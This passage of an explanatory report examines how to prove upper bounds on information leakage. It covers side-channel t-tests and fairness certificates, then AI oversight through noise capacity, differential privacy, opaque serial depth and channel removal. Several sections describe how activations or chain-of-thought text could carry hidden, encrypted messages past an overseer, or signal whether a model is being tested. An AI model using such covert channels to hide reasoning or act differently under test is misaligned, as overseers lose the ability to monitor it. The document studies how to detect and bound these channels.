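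Missed leaks are the larger concern for anyone certifying that a chip is safe. Whitnall and Oswald carried out successful attacks on three devices to measure how small a leak an attacker could use. The weakest usable signals were differences in means of 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.04 at a single point, with a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, takes about 32,500 recordings, more than three times the number specified for the lower level. The 4.5 threshold reduces false alarms but makes missed leaks more likely, and by the same formula it would raise the number of recordings needed to about 92,000.

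Better-protected chips leak less, but determined attackers collect more data. Whitnall and Oswald cite successful attacks that used up to 500 million recordings. A test with the standard's sample sizes would detect a difference of 0.001 standard deviations in the right direction only 3 or 4 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. Reliable detection would take about 52 million recordings.

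More recordings would not reveal a leak if the averages are equal. Suppose a chip's power use depends on how many of the eight bits in a byte are 1. Random bytes contain four 1s on average, so a fixed input that produces a byte with four 1s gives the same average power use as the random inputs. Testers reduce the risk of missing a leak by examining many steps of the encryption, where the fixed input will usually produce other values.

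Leakage can also be spread over several points. Chip designers often protect a secret bit by masking it. The chip picks a random bit, combines it with the secret bit as in a one-time pad, and handles the random bit and the result at different moments. The standard's version of TVLA examines one point at a time, so it would miss a leak that appears only when the two moments are combined. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) likewise finds that applying the test directly to masked chips is not sufficient. Extended versions combine several points before running the t-test, but a recording with 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs to test.

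Network traffic can leak information that is spread over many features. Liu and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that measured this leakage on Tor, a system that hides which websites people visit. Identifying one of 100 equally likely sites takes 6.64 bits. No single feature of the encrypted traffic, such as the number of packets sent, revealed more than 3.45 bits, and more than half of the features revealed less than one bit. Together, the features revealed about 6.6 bits.

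The main argument for TVLA is that the alternative is to try every known attack, which Whitnall and Oswald themselves call unsustainable because the number of attacks keeps growing. Goodwill, one of the test's designers, points out in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing* (2017) that TVLA takes a limited amount of time and lets testers use a known key and known data, so they can look for dependence without first recovering a secret. Testers also don't have to guess where the leak is, because they compare fixed with random inputs.

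These advantages make TVLA a good screen, since a failure shows engineers which moment in the computation to examine. Standaert objects to calling a device "safe" because it passes, when nobody has defined what "safe" means. Whitnall and Oswald argue that a pass is informative only if testers can also state the test's power to detect a leak of a given size. The result also depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. Goodwill asks manufacturers to supply circuit diagrams, measurement points and timing signals to help testers find the signal, since a leaky chip can pass if they measure in the wrong place.

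## When can an upper bound on leakage be proved?

No sample can give a useful upper bound on leakage if U can take enough different values, as the random table showed. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves a similar result for any encoder that never gives two inputs the same representation. A valid bound therefore requires first restricting the channel, for example by limiting U to a few values or adding noise to it, and then measuring or calculating how much the channel can leak.

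### Channels with few values

Research on fairness provides an example. Suppose an organisation wants to share data about people without letting recipients treat older and younger people differently. It can release a processed version of each record, but it can't control which classifiers the recipients will train. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) processes the records with a decision tree, which uses a series of questions to assign each record to one of k cells. Every record in a cell gets the same representation. Here the cell is U and the sensitive attribute is S.

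They list five requirements for a practical certificate:

- It holds with high probability for the sample actually collected, not just on average over possible samples.
- It holds at the actual sample size, not just in the limit of infinite data.
- It assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.
- It covers every classifier that a recipient might train.
- Someone has computed it on real data and obtained a value below 1, the largest possible gap.

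The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often a classifier g answers "yes". To bound it, treat each "yes" as a guess that S = 1. The balanced accuracy of g is its average accuracy over the two groups:

BA(g) = ½ [Pr(g = 0 | S = 0) + Pr(g = 1 | S = 1)] = ½ + ½ [Pr(g = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(g = 1 | S = 0)]

The last bracket equals the gap up to sign, so no classifier can have a gap larger than 2 × BA(h*) − 1, where h* is the best possible guesser of S. Nobody knows how to compute h* for a neural network's activations. With k cells it is easy, because in each cell h* guesses whichever group has the larger fraction of its members there. If the two groups are the same size overall, BA(h*) is the average share of the larger group in each cell, weighted by cell frequency.

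FARE estimates this quantity in three steps and allows a 5 percent chance of error in total:

1. Bound the overall share of each group.
2. In each cell, use held-out data to put an upper limit on the share of the larger group. The limit comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Each cell gets an equal part of the allowed error, so that all k limits hold at once.
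3. Average the limits on further data, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality for uncertainty about how common each cell is.

Suppose an overseer plants hints by flipping a fair coin, which makes step 1 unnecessary. U has 16 equally common values, and the audit uses 10,000 prompts, or 625 per value. Even if hints appear in exactly half of the prompts for every value, the upper limit on the hint rate for each value is about 56 percent, so the certified gap is 12 percentage points. With 256 values and 40 prompts for each, the certified gap rises to 57 points. The channel may leak nothing in either case, because the gaps come only from the overseer's uncertainty about the hint rate for each value.

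The same effect appears in Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, where they varied the maximum number of cells:

| Setting | Cells (at most) | Accuracy on the task | Measured gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Favours fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Favours accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| Favours accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

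In the setting that favours accuracy, going from 3 cells to 50 lowered the measured gap but more than doubled the certified one.

On a set of patient records, with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3 percent accuracy and a measured gap of 26.2 points. The certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below the certificate.

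Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found FARE's certificates loose, often several times the gap a user wanted to guarantee. Their alternative doesn't restrict the form of the representation. It trains an adversary to predict S, computes a confidence limit on the adversary's gap from held-out data, and returns no representation if the limit is too high. In their experiments, the true gap stayed below the chosen threshold at least 90 percent of the time, as intended. But the proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network. The certificate therefore has the same weakness as a failed probe, because a better adversary could find a gap above the certified limit.

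### The sample size for a finite table

A general formula shows how the number of values affects the sample an overseer needs. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, use a bound on the total error in an estimated table of probabilities. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute errors in all the cells. For a table with M cells, it is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α if the number of samples is at least

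n = (2/ε²) × ln[(2^M − 2)/α]

With 16 channel values and a yes-or-no S, the table has 32 cells. For an L1 error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 5,036 samples.

An L1 error of 0.1 means that the estimated probability of any event is off by at most 5 percentage points. A correct guess of S is such an event, so the limit applies to every rule for guessing S. If the best rule is right for 52 percent of the sample, no rule is right more than 57 percent of the time on new prompts from the same source.

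For an S that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this also limits the leakage in bits. Within a cell, the entropy of S is at least twice the share of the rarer value, so I(U;S) can't exceed 2 × 0.57 − 1, or 0.14 bits. Stefani and colleagues' formula for mutual information is much looser. At this sample size its margin is 1.3 bits either side, which is useless for a one-bit secret. Reducing it to 0.1 bits would take about 1.9 million samples. They acknowledge that their intervals are not particularly tight. In an example with only four cells, 100,000 samples and a true value of 0.53 bits, the interval ran from 0.38 to 0.69. A refined method that uses the observed frequencies narrowed it to between 0.52 and 0.55.

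At an L1 error of 0.1, each additional cell in the table requires about 139 more samples. Twenty on-or-off units have about a million combinations, which would require 290 million labelled prompts. Rounding each of 4,096 activations to on or off would require a number of prompts with more than 1,200 digits.

Long outputs cause the same problem. A channel with 16 values per token has 16^33 combinations over 33 tokens, enough to carry the 129-bit message in the earlier secret-key example. An audit of one token at a time would miss that message, so the overseer has to restrict everything the channel carries for a prompt.

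### Adding noise

Noise can limit a channel without any sampling. Suppose the model adds fresh random noise to U before anything else reads it. By the data processing inequality, a reader of the noisy version can't learn more about S than the noisy version reveals about the original U. The most it can reveal is the channel's capacity. For d coordinates with independent Gaussian noise, the capacity is

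C = (d/2) × log₂(1 + SNR) bits per token

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average variance of the signal per coordinate divided by the variance of the noise. For 4,096 coordinates the capacities are:

| SNR | Size of noise relative to signal | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 2,048 bits |
| 0.01 | 10 times | 29 bits |
| 0.0001 | 100 times | 0.3 bits |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 times | 0.003 bits |

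Even when the noise is ten times as large as the signal, about 29 bits can leak, which is enough to identify one item out of about 700 million. Each coordinate carries very little information, but a reader can combine thousands of them.

The formula holds for every S and every way of encoding it, including encryption with a secret key. If the model enforces the limit on signal strength for every token, the bound also holds for any mix of prompts, even if some contain rare triggers or the model behaves differently during tests. The bound also applies to the conditional question, which is hard to test. As long as K is computed without access to the noise, U can add at most C bits to what K reveals.

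The drawback is that the limit covers harmless information too. A capacity of 29 bits gives no useful bound on how much of a one-bit secret can leak, and reducing the capacity far below one bit would prevent U from performing most of its intended function.

An overseer can get more from moderate noise by combining it with measurement. Gitiaux and Rangwala study an auditor that estimates the distribution of the noisy U for each value of S and guesses whichever value makes the observed U more likely. If the length of U before noise is never more than R, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, this auditor's gap falls short of the best possible reader's by an average of at most

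2 exp(R²/2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of samples with S = 0 and S = 1. With R equal to σ and 10,000 samples of each kind, the shortfall is at most 6.6 percentage points. At this noise level, 4,096 coordinates have a capacity of about 0.72 bits, which by itself would allow a reader to guess S with up to 95 percent accuracy. Sampling can therefore rule out leaks that the capacity limit allows.

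The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula, but R usually grows with it. With 4,096 coordinates and an SNR of 0.01 per coordinate, R²/σ² is about 41, and limiting the shortfall to 10 points would require about 10²¹ samples of each kind.

Gitiaux and Rangwala compared noise with adversarial training on two artificial data sets. On one, an adversary trained along with the encoder measured a gap of 5 points, but a network trained later on the finished representation measured 79. With noise, the auditor measured 8 points and the later network measured 13. The noise made reconstructions of the original data much worse on this data set, though not on the other. On both data sets, the later network's figure with noise was 5 or 6 points higher than the auditor's, so an overseer would need to add a margin for error before treating the auditor's figure as an upper bound.

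### The comparison with differential privacy

Differential privacy, a widely used standard for protecting individual records in a data set, also relies on noise. Applied to a hint in a prompt, it would require that for every prompt r and every set A of possible channel values,

Pr(U in A | r, with hint) ≤ e^ε × Pr(U in A | r, without hint)

and the same with the two cases swapped. When ε is 0, the hint has no effect on the distribution of U. When hints are present half the time, a reader who knows the rest of the prompt can guess correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5 percent for ε = 0.1. Later processing of U can't weaken the guarantee.

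The upper bound on ε comes from a proof about how the system adds noise, while an audit can only provide a lower bound. Suppose a developer claims that ε is 0.1, but an attack correctly identifies 60 percent of prompts with hints and wrongly flags 40 percent of those without. If those rates are accurate, ε must be at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the claim is false and the code or the proof has an error. A failed attack, like a failed probe, doesn't confirm the claim.

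*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. One prompt that makes the model leak is a witness, which anyone can check by running the model. Certification has to cover every prompt up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

Della Penna (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Beyond Self-Resolution* about systems in which a language model evaluates paid advice. In these systems, leakage means that an adviser's report influences the label that determines the adviser's own payment. Della Penna argues that black-box audits can't certify that this influence is small when there are many possible labels, so the guarantee has to come from the system's design, for example from making the evaluator differentially private.

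Proofs of differential privacy also assume a very well-informed attacker. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), the attacker knows every training record except one and sees every noisy update during training. The paper derives a limit, in bits, on how much any reconstruction can reveal about the missing record. This limit also holds against a weaker attacker who sees only the finished model.

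Differential privacy is easier to achieve for training data than for prompts. A single record has little effect on a model trained on a million others, so modest noise can hide it. A hint is part of the one prompt the model is answering, so the noise has to hide the hint's whole effect on U. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up, so after 50 tokens with ε = 0.1 each, the limit on a reader's accuracy rises from 52.5 to 99.3 percent. More careful accounting gives a lower limit, but it still rises with every token.

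### Opaque serial depth

The architecture of a model that reasons in writing provides another kind of upper bound. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything down. The paper represents the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and marks the written tokens as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

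Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

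In a standard transformer, information can pass from the last layer back to the first only through a written token, so the depth hardly depends on how long the model reasons. If the smallest Gemma fed its internal state back into itself for 1,000 steps without writing any tokens, the bound would rise to about 4.5 million. With a persistent memory that stores activations, the depth would have no bound in terms of the model's size and the length of its text.

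The result depends on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training. A token counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or similar material, if nobody has since added new kinds of output, and if nobody has modified the model to treat tokens as code for something else. An earlier version of that work from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an approximate formula for standard transformers:

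depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17)

A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 4,900. Doubling the width increases the depth by only 5 percent, but running the same layers ten times in a loop would multiply it by ten. No openly available model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 by this measure. The Gemma figures use different rules for counting steps.

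Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to let outside experts verify the figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks.

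A dispute about OpenAI's model Astra shows why verified figures would help. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra reuses its layers in a loop, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check this without more information about the architecture.

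Opaque serial depth limits unwritten computation but does not limit information. Copying a hint into U takes almost no depth, and masking it with a one-time pad takes one more operation. A low depth is evidence against long unwritten plans, but this depends on which tasks need many sequential steps, and nobody has proved that need for most tasks. The measure also treats text as readable by definition. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the depth unchanged even if it makes the chain of thought illegible.

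### Removing the channel

If nothing passes through U, then U leaks nothing, and the overseer needs no sample to establish this. But this holds only if the channel is absent when the model is in use. Suppose an overseer switches off the residual in a test and the model gives the same answers to 1,000 prompts. This shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the residual changes fewer than 0.3 percent of answers to prompts of that kind. If the overseer then switches it back on, the residual can carry as much information as before.

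An upper bound proved for rounded or noisy activations applies to the model only if later layers receive nothing but those altered values. Stefani and colleagues note that rounding a continuous variable for analysis gives only a lower limit on its mutual information, because the discarded digits may contain more. FARE's certificate is valid because recipients get only the cell each input falls into. If an overseer sorts activations into 16 groups for an audit but the final layer still reads the originals, the certificate covers only the group labels, which the model doesn't use.

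Removal can reduce accuracy, as it did when Steerling-8B's residual was removed. It also has to cover every path. If only the residual were removed, the unlabelled concepts would still reach the output.

When a model reasons in writing, a developer could give the chain of thought to a second copy of the model that never sees the prompt, and have that copy write the answer. Any effect of the hint on the answer would then have to pass through the text, so given K, the answer would reveal nothing further about S. Deleting the stored activations before the answer would not achieve this, because the model could recompute them from the prompt and the text. With the second copy, the text would have to restate everything needed from the question, and it could still contain a hidden message, but the overseer would know to look for it there.

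### What the bounds leave open

Bounds based on samples need a label for S on every prompt in the audit. Capacity limits and removal need no labels, but an overseer still has to decide which facts matter before judging whether a capacity of 0.3 bits is acceptable.

Sampled bounds also apply only to data like those in the sample. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015, and its results were somewhat worse on data from 2016 than on data from 2015.

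How much protection a leakage limit gives depends on the size of the secret. At 0.3 bits per token, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take more than 400 tokens, but four tokens could be enough to send later layers the one bit indicating whether the model is being tested.
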